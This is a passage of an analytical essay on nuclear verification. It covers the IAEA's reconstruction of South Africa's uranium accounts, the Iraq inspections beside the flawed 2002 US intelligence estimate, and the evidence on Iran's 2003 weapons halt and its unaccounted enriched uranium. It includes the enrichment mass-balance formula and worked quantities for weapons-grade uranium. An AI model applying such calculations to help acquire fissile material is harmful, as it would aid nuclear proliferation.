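On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents. Staff finished on 23 March, and the next day de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and given them up. So most of the classified paperwork was gone before any inspector could ask for it. Kelley's first lesson for future cases is to analyse evidence thoroughly before destroying it.

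### Reconstructing the uranium

The inspectors concentrated on the highly enriched uranium, which is by far the hardest part of such a bomb to obtain. An enrichment plant takes in uranium and divides it into a product richer in uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, and a waste stream with less of it. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount coming out must equal the amount going in. For a plant with one product, that gives:

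*H* = *F*(*f* − *w*) / (*h* − *w*)

*H* is the mass of highly enriched uranium and *F* is the mass of uranium fed in. *f*, *h* and *w* are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste.

A hypothetical example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and enriches it to 90%. If the waste averaged 0.30% uranium-235, the plant made 458 kg of highly enriched uranium. If the waste averaged 0.35%, it made 403 kg. The difference contains about 50 kg of uranium-235, twice the amount that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. A small error in old waste records can therefore make it look as if enough uranium for a weapon is missing, or conceal that it is.

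In 1992 the inspectors' calculations of nuclear material did not balance for either of South Africa's two enrichment plants. The inspectors gave priority to the pilot plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs. On four further visits they questioned AEC officials and went back through the records of particular runs and shutdowns, until the discrepancy had shrunk substantially.

They also estimated how much the plant could have produced, given how it had run. To do this, they examined many thousands of operating records, as well as technical reports on problems such as chemical losses specific to that plant. The estimate was consistent with the declared stock.

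Both calculations relied on the AEC's own paperwork, so neither was an independent test. But anyone hiding enough uranium for a bomb would have had to falsify the feed figures, the waste figures and the operating records of a plant that ran for over a decade, and make them all agree. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who had all worked on IAEA safeguards, wrote in 1995 that the work needed wide cooperation from the South Africans. Inspectors had to get into disused plants and their archives.

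The inspectors also measured the material itself. In August 1992 they inventoried it at the country's nuclear sites almost simultaneously, which makes it hard for a state to have the same batch counted twice. After de Klerk's announcement they audited the transfers between the AEC and Armscor and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium sent for weapons had come back. By September 1993 the agency had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites.

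Kelley, the only vetted weapons engineer on the IAEA's payroll, estimates that checking the weapons took about 30 person-days of fieldwork, compared with hundreds for the uranium. The team interviewed the programme's main staff and compared the log books for each bomb with the handwritten lists of dismantled parts. They matched identification numbers on the surviving pieces and watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete.

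The team visited vaults, workshops, firing ranges and an abandoned coal mine, including places that South Africa had not listed. Kelley says that the government granted every request. At one firing site, the team unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium and determined that the contamination came from a workshop that had handled both enriched and natural uranium. With less access, the traces could have remained suspicious for years.

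### What the IAEA accepted without proof

The inspections left several gaps. Inspectors still could not reconcile the uranium figures for the larger plant. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental devices, because staff had regarded it as ordinary metal. It also had no records of how staff had taken apart the first bomb's other components. By agreement, the inspectors did not investigate the foreign suppliers, who might have been prosecuted if identified, or the military systems that would have delivered the bombs.

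The agency nevertheless found it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's output matched its feed, given the normal uncertainties in old operating records. It did not publish the size of the remaining discrepancy, so readers cannot work out whether it was less than the amount needed for a bomb.

The other gaps were easier to tolerate. The larger plant was designed to produce low-enriched uranium, which, like natural and depleted uranium, cannot fuel this kind of bomb. The IAEA had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. It also had a standing invitation to return to any site connected with the programme, so it could still look for mistakes after accepting the account in 1993.

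South Africa's motives also helped, because it had volunteered the information and wanted the world to believe it. Kelley says that trust was high enough for the country to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under ordinary inspection. Still, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, and inspectors were working out the contents of some waste until 2012.

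Nobody could easily repeat the investigation today. In 1993 the inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining sensitive parts and drawings, and the archive records after three months, because the designs could have helped another country build a bomb. According to Kelley, in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its own files on the day-to-day work, and when some turned up in 2008, they were shredded.

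### How Iraq lost its credibility

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq broke an agreement with the IAEA that required it to declare all its nuclear material and facilities. On the third night of the air campaign, American aircraft bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that was also producing uranium concentrate. Kelley writes that the United States had known about it but the IAEA had not.

American intelligence agencies had also missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a much larger programme than they had expected, with several methods of enriching uranium. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) traces much of the later intelligence failure to this surprise. President George W. Bush had set up the commission, under federal appeals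 judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, after American forces failed to find weapons in Iraq.

Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to let international inspectors supervise the destruction of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body called UNSCOM handled the rest. That summer Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the arms industry, had large stocks destroyed without telling the inspectors. Iraq later said it had also destroyed most of the documents.

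Iraq also kept lying about biological weapons. It had built a plant called Al Hakam and produced more than 27,000 litres of biological agent there in only two years. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, describes in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) how Iraq passed the plant off as civilian from 1991 to 1995. After UNSCOM gathered overwhelming evidence of a biological programme, Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agent on a large scale, but still denied having made any weapons.

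In August 1995 Kamel defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm, and then made new declarations about its past programmes. Kamel also told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons, but this did not become public until Newsweek reported it in February 2003.

The farm documents helped the inspectors but badly damaged Iraq's reputation by proving that it had deceived them. According to a later American investigation, summarised in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (Kerr, 2004), Iraq concluded from this that handing over evidence brought more scrutiny and longer sanctions.

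According to the IAEA (2003), no nuclear disarmament issues remained unresolved in Iraq by December 1998, when inspections ended. Inspectors removed tonnes of nuclear material from the country. The Arms Control Association notes that UNSCOM had much more trouble accounting for Iraq's other weapons. Part of the reason is that inspectors can weigh enriched uranium but not chemical agent destroyed years earlier.

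For chemical and biological weapons, inspectors had to start with what Iraq had made or imported, then subtract what it had used, what had been lost in the war and what they had seen destroyed. They could only estimate the quantities that Iraq had destroyed in secret in 1991. Any remainder could be a hidden stock or an error in the estimate. By March 2003 UNMOVIC had identified about 100 unresolved issues, grouped into 29 clusters.

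### The October 2002 estimate beside the inspections

In September 2002, during the debate over military action, senators asked the US intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment. The agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. They finished the estimate within weeks. The government later declassified the main findings as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002).

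The table compares the estimate with what UN inspectors had reported by March 2003 and with the 2004 findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion.

| Subject | US estimate, October 2002 | UN inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Restarted, in most agencies' view | No evidence of a revival | Ended in 1991 |
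| Aluminium tubes | For enriching uranium, in most agencies' view | Probably for rockets | For rockets |
| Chemical weapons | Production resumed; probably 100–500 tonnes in stock | No new activity found; old stocks unaccounted for | Undeclared stock destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
| Biological weapons | Active programme with mobile factories | No new activity found; mobile factories not ruled out | Weapons apparently destroyed in 1991–92; no mobile factories |
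| Missiles | Ranges beyond the UN limit | One type over the limit | One banned type produced; others in development |

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. By the time they left on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had made about 730 inspections at some 410 sites, and the IAEA had made nearly 240 at about 150. The chief inspectors repeatedly told the Security Council that Iraq was cooperating well on process but had provided too little substantive evidence of disarmament, as the Congressional Research Service (2003) records.

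Those visits were stronger evidence about some weapons than others. A uranium enrichment programme needs large facilities, specialised equipment and trained staff, and the IAEA knew Iraq's earlier programme well. A biological laboratory on a lorry is much harder to find. UNMOVIC noted that Iraq had many thousands of suitable vehicles and that crews could have dismantled such a laboratory before inspectors arrived.

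Suppose that the inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting a revived nuclear programme but only a 30% chance of detecting mobile laboratories. Someone who began 80% sure that each existed should have been 29% sure of the nuclear programme and 74% sure of the laboratories after the inspectors found neither. These figures are invented, but they show how the same empty search could reasonably have led someone to doubt the nuclear programme while still believing that the laboratories existed.

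The inspectors did find a violation. Iraq had tested its Al Samoud 2 missile to 183 kilometres, beyond the UN limit of 150. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq began doing so on 1 March 2003.

#### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear case rested mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to import. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, whose staff knew the most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were poorly suited to enrichment and more likely meant for artillery rockets.

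The rocket explanation was easy to test. The WMD Commission found that the tubes matched, in material and dimensions, those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Yet the US Army's conventional-weapons experts judged rocket use "highly unlikely", and their two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

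The number of tubes was another clue. An American nuclear laboratory found that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but so inefficiently that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough for one bomb a year. Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking its first bomb had ever run that many.

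The rocket explanation left investigators wondering why Iraq wanted such precise tubes from abroad when it had accepted lower-quality ones for the same rockets. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. It found no programme to build a centrifuge of that size.

#### The Niger documents

The estimate also mentioned a foreign intelligence report that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium concentrate. Most agencies gave this little weight when assessing Iraq's nuclear programme, and it was not among the estimate's key judgements. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious".

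In February 2003 the IAEA received copies of the documents behind the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, and compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. US agencies later withdrew the reporting. Investigators eventually found records of a Ugandan businessman's attempt to sell uranium to an Iraqi embassy in 2001, which the embassy had turned down, citing the sanctions.

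#### Curveball

Almost all American intelligence on the supposed mobile biological weapons factories came from one Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission blames defence intelligence officials for not vetting him and CIA analysts for trusting his stories because they matched what the analysts already believed.

UNMOVIC heard about the factories from several governments and found their reports "reasonably consistent", but it had no direct access to the original sources. If most of the reports came from Curveball, as seems likely, their consistency did not corroborate them. The commission found a similar problem in the president's daily briefings, where repeated reports on a subject looked like confirmation even when they had the same source.

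#### The State Department's dissent

INR was the only agency to reject the conclusion that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. It still believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire the means to build them. But it found no "compelling case" that Iraq had an organised programme, so it would not predict when Iraq might build a bomb. It thought the tubes were probably for rockets.

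The Energy Department agreed with INR about the tubes but sided with the other agencies about the programme. It based its view of the programme partly on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and partly on the reports of African uranium, which the other agencies had largely discounted. So these agencies reached the same conclusion partly by relying on evidence that others among them rejected.

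### What the public version left out

In October 2002, a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA published an unclassified version of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two texts. The CIA had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings. "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" became a flat statement that Iraq had them. ("BW" is biological warfare.)

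The public version did not mention the dissents by INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force. It usually referred instead to what "most analysts" believed, and only once explained why others disagreed. The CIA also left out the table of confidence levels and the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. The agencies did include such a table in their public findings on Iran in 2007. The public version added that Iraq could use biological weapons against the American homeland. A few other omissions, however, made the text less alarming.

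An Australian parliamentary committee later reprinted the declassified findings in an appendix and marked the missing words, which show how much of the uncertainty had been left out.

Protecting sources and methods does not explain most of these changes. Removing "we judge" does not protect an informant, and analysts could have disclosed that experts disagreed about a tube without revealing how they obtained it. The White House released many of the missing passages in July 2003. The Iraqi government had fallen by then, so some details may have become safer to publish, but it is hard to see why that would apply to the State Department's opinion.

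Members of Congress could read the dissents in the classified version, but they too would have struggled to see how weak the sources were, because the estimate did not make clear how little evidence supported its main judgements. Serious doubts about Curveball emerged inside the agencies after they had finished the estimate. Secretary of State Colin Powell had a security clearance, but nobody passed these doubts on to him while he was trying to remove questionable material from a speech to the Security Council. The speech drew on another informant, whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier.

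### What the searchers found

Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group when it reported in 2004, told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and ended its nuclear programme after the Gulf War. Saddam had hoped to resume some of the work once the UN lifted sanctions. The group did find a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions.

The group's negative findings are unusually credible because the government that sent it had strong reasons to want weapons found. The group also had captured documents and could question former officials. But looters had stripped many sites, the insurgency made travel dangerous, and weapons scientists were reluctant to talk. Kerr notes that the group itself admitted it was in most ways less able to gather information than the UN inspectors had been.

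In 2005 the Silberman-Robb commission concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. They had collected little good information, analysed it badly and failed to say how much they were assuming. The commission didn't blame them for suspecting Iraq, given its history, or for missing what only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew, including some of his decisions to stop work and destroy stocks.

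It criticised how a reasonable hypothesis turned into a presumption. Analysts "shifted the burden of proof" and required evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". The CIA also suggested that it had so little information partly because Iraq was good at hiding things, which meant that almost nothing could have counted against the theory.

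The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though it relied partly on the analysts' own denials. It had no authority to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence, so it could not settle the wider argument about responsibility for the war.

### Who had to prove it

Iraq had a legal duty to show that it had disarmed. Resolution 687 required it to destroy its weapons under supervision. Later terms, as summarised by the UN, required it to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally and actively". UNMOVIC wrote in March 2003 that the onus was "clearly on Iraq" to provide the information inspectors needed.

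There were good reasons to put the burden of proof on Iraq. At least some Iraqis knew what the country had done, while inspectors had to reconstruct it. Iraq had also lied about biological weapons for four years while inspectors were in the country. And if a government could escape its obligations by destroying its records, any government that cheated would have a reason to destroy them.

Iraq could not produce records that no longer existed. A draft resolution of 7 March 2003, reproduced by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, would have given Iraq until 17 March to convince the Security Council that it was handing over all prohibited weapons and "all information regarding prior destruction". If Iraq had no weapons and few records, it could not have met those terms in full, however willing it was.

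Failing to account for old weapons could therefore breach Iraq's obligations without being much evidence that it still had them. Suppose that Iraq would have failed to close the accounting gaps 95% of the time if it had hidden stocks, and 90% of the time if it had disarmed but was missing records. An outsider who thought hidden stocks were 50% likely would raise that estimate only to 51% after Iraq failed. Iraq's history of deception was a good reason to start with a higher figure, but an analyst who had already allowed for it should not have counted it again each time Iraq failed to produce a document.

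Iraq could have done more to help inspectors, even without the missing records. It named fewer than 132 experts from its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC knew of over 325 people who had done research or held positions of responsibility in production at one site alone. It also failed to adequately identify the suppliers of imported missile parts in almost 500 cases. UNMOVIC asked for these names, along with employment records, private interviews with scientists and help in setting up road and rail checks.

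These failures are better evidence against Iraq than the lack of old destruction records, because a disarmed state could have corrected many of them. But Iraq had another plausible motive for hiding its suppliers, since it was evading sanctions and developing missiles that it had not fully declared. South Africa had also kept its foreign suppliers secret, with the IAEA's agreement.

Iraq did make some late efforts. In early 2003 it handed over papers on anthrax and the nerve agent VX, though many of these repeated earlier declarations. It also began excavating a site where it said it had destroyed weapons in 1991. Physical evidence from the site could have made up for some of the missing paperwork.

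UNMOVIC recognised that some questions might never have a satisfactory answer and suggested that continued monitoring could partly make up for this. David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group before Duelfer, said in 2004 that monitoring would have caught a restarted nuclear programme or the industrial production of missiles. He thought it would not have stopped small-scale cheating on chemical and biological weapons and might have missed imported missiles.

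## Iran: a weapons programme said to have stopped in 2003

In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The same agencies had previously described weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Later evidence mostly supports their conclusion that Iran stopped its large, organised effort to make a bomb, but it also suggests that some of the research continued. Since June 2025 inspectors have been unable to say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is.

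### The 2007 estimate

The public knows the agencies' conclusions from the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), the declassified findings of a much longer National Intelligence Estimate. The council coordinates such estimates. The main findings came with different levels of confidence:

| Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Military bodies were developing nuclear weapons under government direction until autumn 2003 | High |
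| Iran halted the programme in autumn 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| The halt covered the entire programme | Moderate, according to the Energy Department and the council |
| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping the option open | Moderate to high |

The agencies said they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Energy Department and the council were less confident that the whole programme had stopped.

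In May 2005 the agencies assessed with high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". That claim was about Iran's intentions, so it could be true even if work had paused. But few readers would have guessed from it that the programme had already been idle for more than a year, as the agencies later judged.

New intelligence changed the agencies' minds in the first half of 2007, according to Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study that the CIA commissioned. Analysts worried that Iran had planted the information, so they checked it repeatedly and wrote an annex on other possible explanations. The full estimate had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes. The published findings contain almost none of this evidence, so outsiders know how confident the agencies were about the halt but not why.

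### What the footnote left out

A footnote to the first sentence defined "nuclear weapons program" as the design of a weapon, the work of turning nuclear material into a usable bomb, and any secret conversion or enrichment of uranium. The definition excluded "Iran's declared civil work related to uranium conversion and enrichment".

This exclusion mattered because a country needs enriched uranium as well as a design, and producing the uranium usually takes longer. Iran had resumed its declared enrichment in January 2006 and was installing centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site. The agencies still thought Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb sometime between 2010 and 2015. Treverton notes that the halt had not changed their timeline.

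Natanz also shows how much depended on the word "declared". According to the IAEA (2011), Iran built the site in secret and declared it only after the agency had learned of it from others. Under the footnote's definition, enrichment work there could have counted as part of a weapons programme until Iran declared it.

The distinction was reasonable in that inspectors visited the declared plants, and the agencies thought Iran would probably use secret ones to make uranium for a weapon. But the definition was poorly suited to the public debate, because the United States and the UN Security Council were trying to stop the declared enrichment.

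The agencies had not written the findings for the public. Congress had asked for an unclassified summary (Carnegie Endowment, 2007), but on 27 November the heads of the agencies decided not to release anything. President Bush overruled them within days, partly because he expected a leak. The findings came out on 3 December, and the first sentence got far more attention than the rest.

Bush called that sentence "eye-popping", and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran declared a "great victory". Bush said that European, Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions faded. Reporters wanted to know why the government had been wrong for two years. Critics accused the administration of exaggerating the threat from Iran as it had in Iraq. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, later said that the agencies would have written the findings "very differently" for a public audience.

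Some analysts noticed the definition immediately. The day after the release, Clawson (2007) argued in *How Much Does Weaponization Matter?* that Iran had merely changed the order of its work, and that this did not slow its progress towards a weapon "by a single day". That is true only while a shortage of uranium limits Iran's progress. If Iran had accumulated enough uranium before finishing a design, the lost years of weapon work would have delayed the weapon.

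Before the Iraq war, the CIA removed many of the caveats from the public text. This time the agencies published the caveats, explained what "high confidence" meant and defined their main term, but most readers still missed that the findings were not about Iran's civil nuclear work. Treverton thinks the findings should have opened with a prominent warning saying so. That would probably have helped more than a footnote, though it is hard to believe that any warning would have drawn as much attention as the news that Iran had stopped its weapons programme.

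#### Why Iran stopped

The agencies attributed the halt mainly to international pressure after the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, attributed it instead to the American invasion of Iraq. The IAEA later received intelligence from member states that similarly tied the decision to worries about security in Iraq and neighbouring countries.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If scrutiny caused the halt, inspections and sanctions might prolong it, but if fear of invasion caused it, the halt might end when the threat receded. Critics thought the threat had receded by 2008, with American forces tied down in Iraq and Afghanistan. They also asked how long the agencies, which had taken four years to detect the halt, would take to notice a restart. According to Treverton, the National Intelligence Council itself was not sure it would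 detect a restart quickly.

### How much of the work stopped

Later investigations found evidence of the same order to stop work in late 2003, but they differ on how much work it ended.

The IAEA's first detailed account appeared in an annex to its November 2011 report. Member states had told the agency that senior Iranian officials abruptly stopped the AMAD Plan, the organised weapons effort run by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Staff stayed on to write up their results, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of their work. Other intelligence indicated that some of the work later resumed, still under Fakhrizadeh, and the agency thought some might be continuing in 2011.

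That amounts to a partial stop, but the evidence for the later work was weaker. The IAEA admitted that it knew less about what happened after 2003. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011) noted that only one unnamed country had reported that Iran tried after 2004 to make parts for a neutron initiator, which starts the chain reaction in a bomb. Two countries had supplied the claims about computer modelling in 2008 and 2009.

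In 2015, Iran agreed to answer these questions as part of the diplomacy that produced that year's nuclear deal. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) again describes a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. Some activities took place afterwards, but the agency concluded that they "were not part of a coordinated effort". It judged that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. It had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009. It also considered one piece of evidence about neutron sources weaker than it had before.

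This supports a halt to the organised programme, followed by scattered research that eventually died out. But the evidence that the research died out is limited. A few specialists working at computers leave little for inspectors to find, and Iran refused to discuss some of its explosives modelling, saying it concerned conventional weapons.

#### The building at Parchin

The agency had more success with a building at Parchin, a military complex. It had intelligence that in 2000 Iran installed a large cylinder there that could contain test explosions of up to 70 kg of high explosive. Inspectors asked to see the location in February 2012 but did not get there until September 2015. Before they arrived, satellite images showed workers covering the main building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground.

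The IAEA's director general found no cylinder inside the building, but this was weak evidence about what had been there before 2004. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but samples showed none of the compounds inspectors would have expected from long-term storage. New satellite images also supported earlier reports of a large cylindrical object at the location in 2000. The inspectors found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material in the building. They therefore had good evidence against Iran's explanation but could not prove what it had done there.

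#### The archive

In April 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israel had taken a large part of Iran's nuclear weapons archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The material taken consisted of about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials estimated to be a fifth of the archive. The next day the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 conclusions in response.

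*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes what six researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center learned when Israeli intelligence officers briefed them in January 2019. The documents showed a programme to make five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test, with a budget and approval from Iran's political leaders. By 2003 Iran had finished a design and was preparing factories, but it had hardly any centrifuges running and no uranium for a bomb. If the documents are genuine, the IAEA was wrong to conclude in 2015 that Iran had not got beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills.

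According to Arnold and colleagues, the archive also shows that Iran halted only part of the programme. It stopped work on large, identifiable facilities, including a tunnel at Parchin for casting and machining uranium parts, where it had not yet installed the equipment it had bought. But in a series of meetings, the programme's leaders decided to continue research on the remaining technical problems. They would do work with a plausible civilian purpose, such as measuring neutrons, openly and the rest in secret.

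Others reject the word "halt" on these grounds. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program* argues that Iran was dividing up its weapons work rather than stopping it. The Washington think tank FDD (2019) likewise contrasts the archive with the 2007 estimate and says the programme continued in a "more circumscribed and diffuse manner".

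| Investigation | Work after 2003 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| US estimate, 2007 | None for several years, though two participants were less sure | Full stop |
| IAEA annex, 2011 | Some activities resumed and may have continued | Partial stop |
| IAEA final assessment, 2015 | Some uncoordinated work, with no credible signs after 2009 | Partial stop, with scattered remnants |
| Archive, taken in 2018 | Large facilities stopped, while leaders planned further open and secret research | Partial stop, with deliberately dispersed work |

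"Partial stop" fits the evidence best. Iran appears to have abandoned its preparations to manufacture and test a bomb, a much bigger change than the critics' language suggests. But if it continued coordinated research on weapon components, it had not halted everything the 2007 footnote defined as a weapons programme. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council were right to have less confidence that the halt covered the whole programme. Treverton's judgement in 2013 that the estimate's main conclusion had "stood the test of time" was reasonable then but now needs that qualification.

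The archive cannot show how long the research went on. Most of the documents date from no later than the mid-2000s, and a plan to continue work is weaker evidence that it continued than a record of results would be. The Harvard group saw only a selection chosen by Israeli officials, included nobody who could read Farsi or authenticate documents, and could not rule out that the papers it did not see were more favourable to Iran. It still thought the archive was real, because the documents were detailed and fitted what was already known. Iran denies that the documents are authentic and called the idea that it would leave such papers in a warehouse "laughably absurd".

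### Testing documents that Iran calls forged

Much of the IAEA's case rested on intelligence from governments it could not name. In 2005 a member state told it about more than a thousand pages of documents, which the agency calls the "alleged studies documentation". They cover work on uranium, high explosives and a new missile payload. The agency had good reason to be careful, because only two years earlier it had exposed the Niger uranium documents as forgeries.

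The IAEA questioned the member state that had supplied the documents about its forensic tests and underlying sources. It then compared the documents with information from more than ten countries, satellite images, published research and interviews with people who had been involved. In one case it independently confirmed the existence and country of origin of a design concept for setting off explosives. It concluded that the information was "overall, credible".

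In early 2008 the agency showed Iran some of this material. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that dismissed the allegations as based on "forged" documents and "fabricated" data. Iran focused on flaws in form and format, but acknowledged that some of the people, places and organisations were real.

Those admissions are weaker evidence than they look, because a competent forger would also use real names and addresses. The same is true of the agency's 2015 visit to two of the workshops described in the documents. The workshops existed and had suitable capabilities, but that does not show that anyone there made missile parts for a nuclear warhead. The images of Parchin are better evidence, because they came from several sources, including a commercial one, and a forger of documents could not easily have arranged them.

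The IAEA said its information came from "a wide variety of independent sources", but outsiders cannot check this without knowing who supplied it. For the same reason, they cannot tell whether the archive independently confirms the earlier intelligence on Parchin or whether both came from Israel.

More openness might reduce the supply of intelligence, because governments fear exposing their sources. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that an international body can ease this fear if it can analyse and act on intelligence while keeping it secret. The paper tests this with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. It finds that after the agency improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

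The increase in sharing supports their theory more directly than the fall in suspected facilities does. The fall could have other causes, because the IAEA also gained stronger inspection rules after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that sharing has a drawback, because it gives governments with good intelligence a quiet influence over the agency. A government can choose which rival to report on and which documents to hand over, and the accused state cannot see what that government left out.

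*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but considers it critical to verifying arms agreements. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) criticises specialists for changing how the IAEA's safeguards work without explaining the changes even to the agency's own member states. The agency could address that criticism without exposing anyone's spies by publishing its rules for testing intelligence and saying how many of its findings depend on intelligence from a single government.

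Public disclosure can make later inspections less useful. After Netanyahu announced the theft of the archive in 2018, satellite images showed Iran removing large amounts of material from a second warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the announcement may have alerted Iran that Israel knew about this site too. Netanyahu named the warehouse publicly that September, and inspectors reportedly visited it only in 2019, when it was largely empty.

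Confidential sharing has its own risks. Israeli officials told the Harvard group that Iran had penetrated the IAEA and sometimes knew in advance what inspectors would ask or where they wanted to go. If so, the agency could not always provide the protection that Carnegie and Carson's solution requires.

Inspectors eventually obtained physical evidence. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). This broadly fits the American claim that the organised programme stopped in 2003. The agency also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 (Institute for Science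 and International Security, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report*, 2025). Nobody outside Iran knows where it went after that. Iran did not deny the contamination at the sites, but suggested that saboteurs had caused it.

### Losing track of the uranium

Iran continued its declared uranium enrichment while the agency investigated its past work. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). No other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to that level. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimated the rest from declarations and operating records.

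The stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. If Iran enriched the stock to 90% and left 20% uranium-235 in the waste, the mass-balance formula used for South Africa gives about 252 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for nine bombs.

The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran. In September Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but it cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency once more stopped its inspections. Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant in early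 June.

The IAEA had therefore lost continuity of knowledge of the material that mattered most, Iran's enriched uranium. By June 2026 it could not give the stock's size, composition or location. In February it had seen regular vehicle traffic outside the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60%, but satellite images cannot show whether the vehicles were carrying any of it.

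The loss will be difficult to repair even if Iran lets inspectors back in. They could weigh and measure whatever uranium they found and compare it with the last estimate, but a shortfall could mean either that bombing had buried or dispersed the missing material or that Iran had moved it. Inspectors also have to worry about hidden centrifuges, because they have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble them.

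#### The plant at Isfahan

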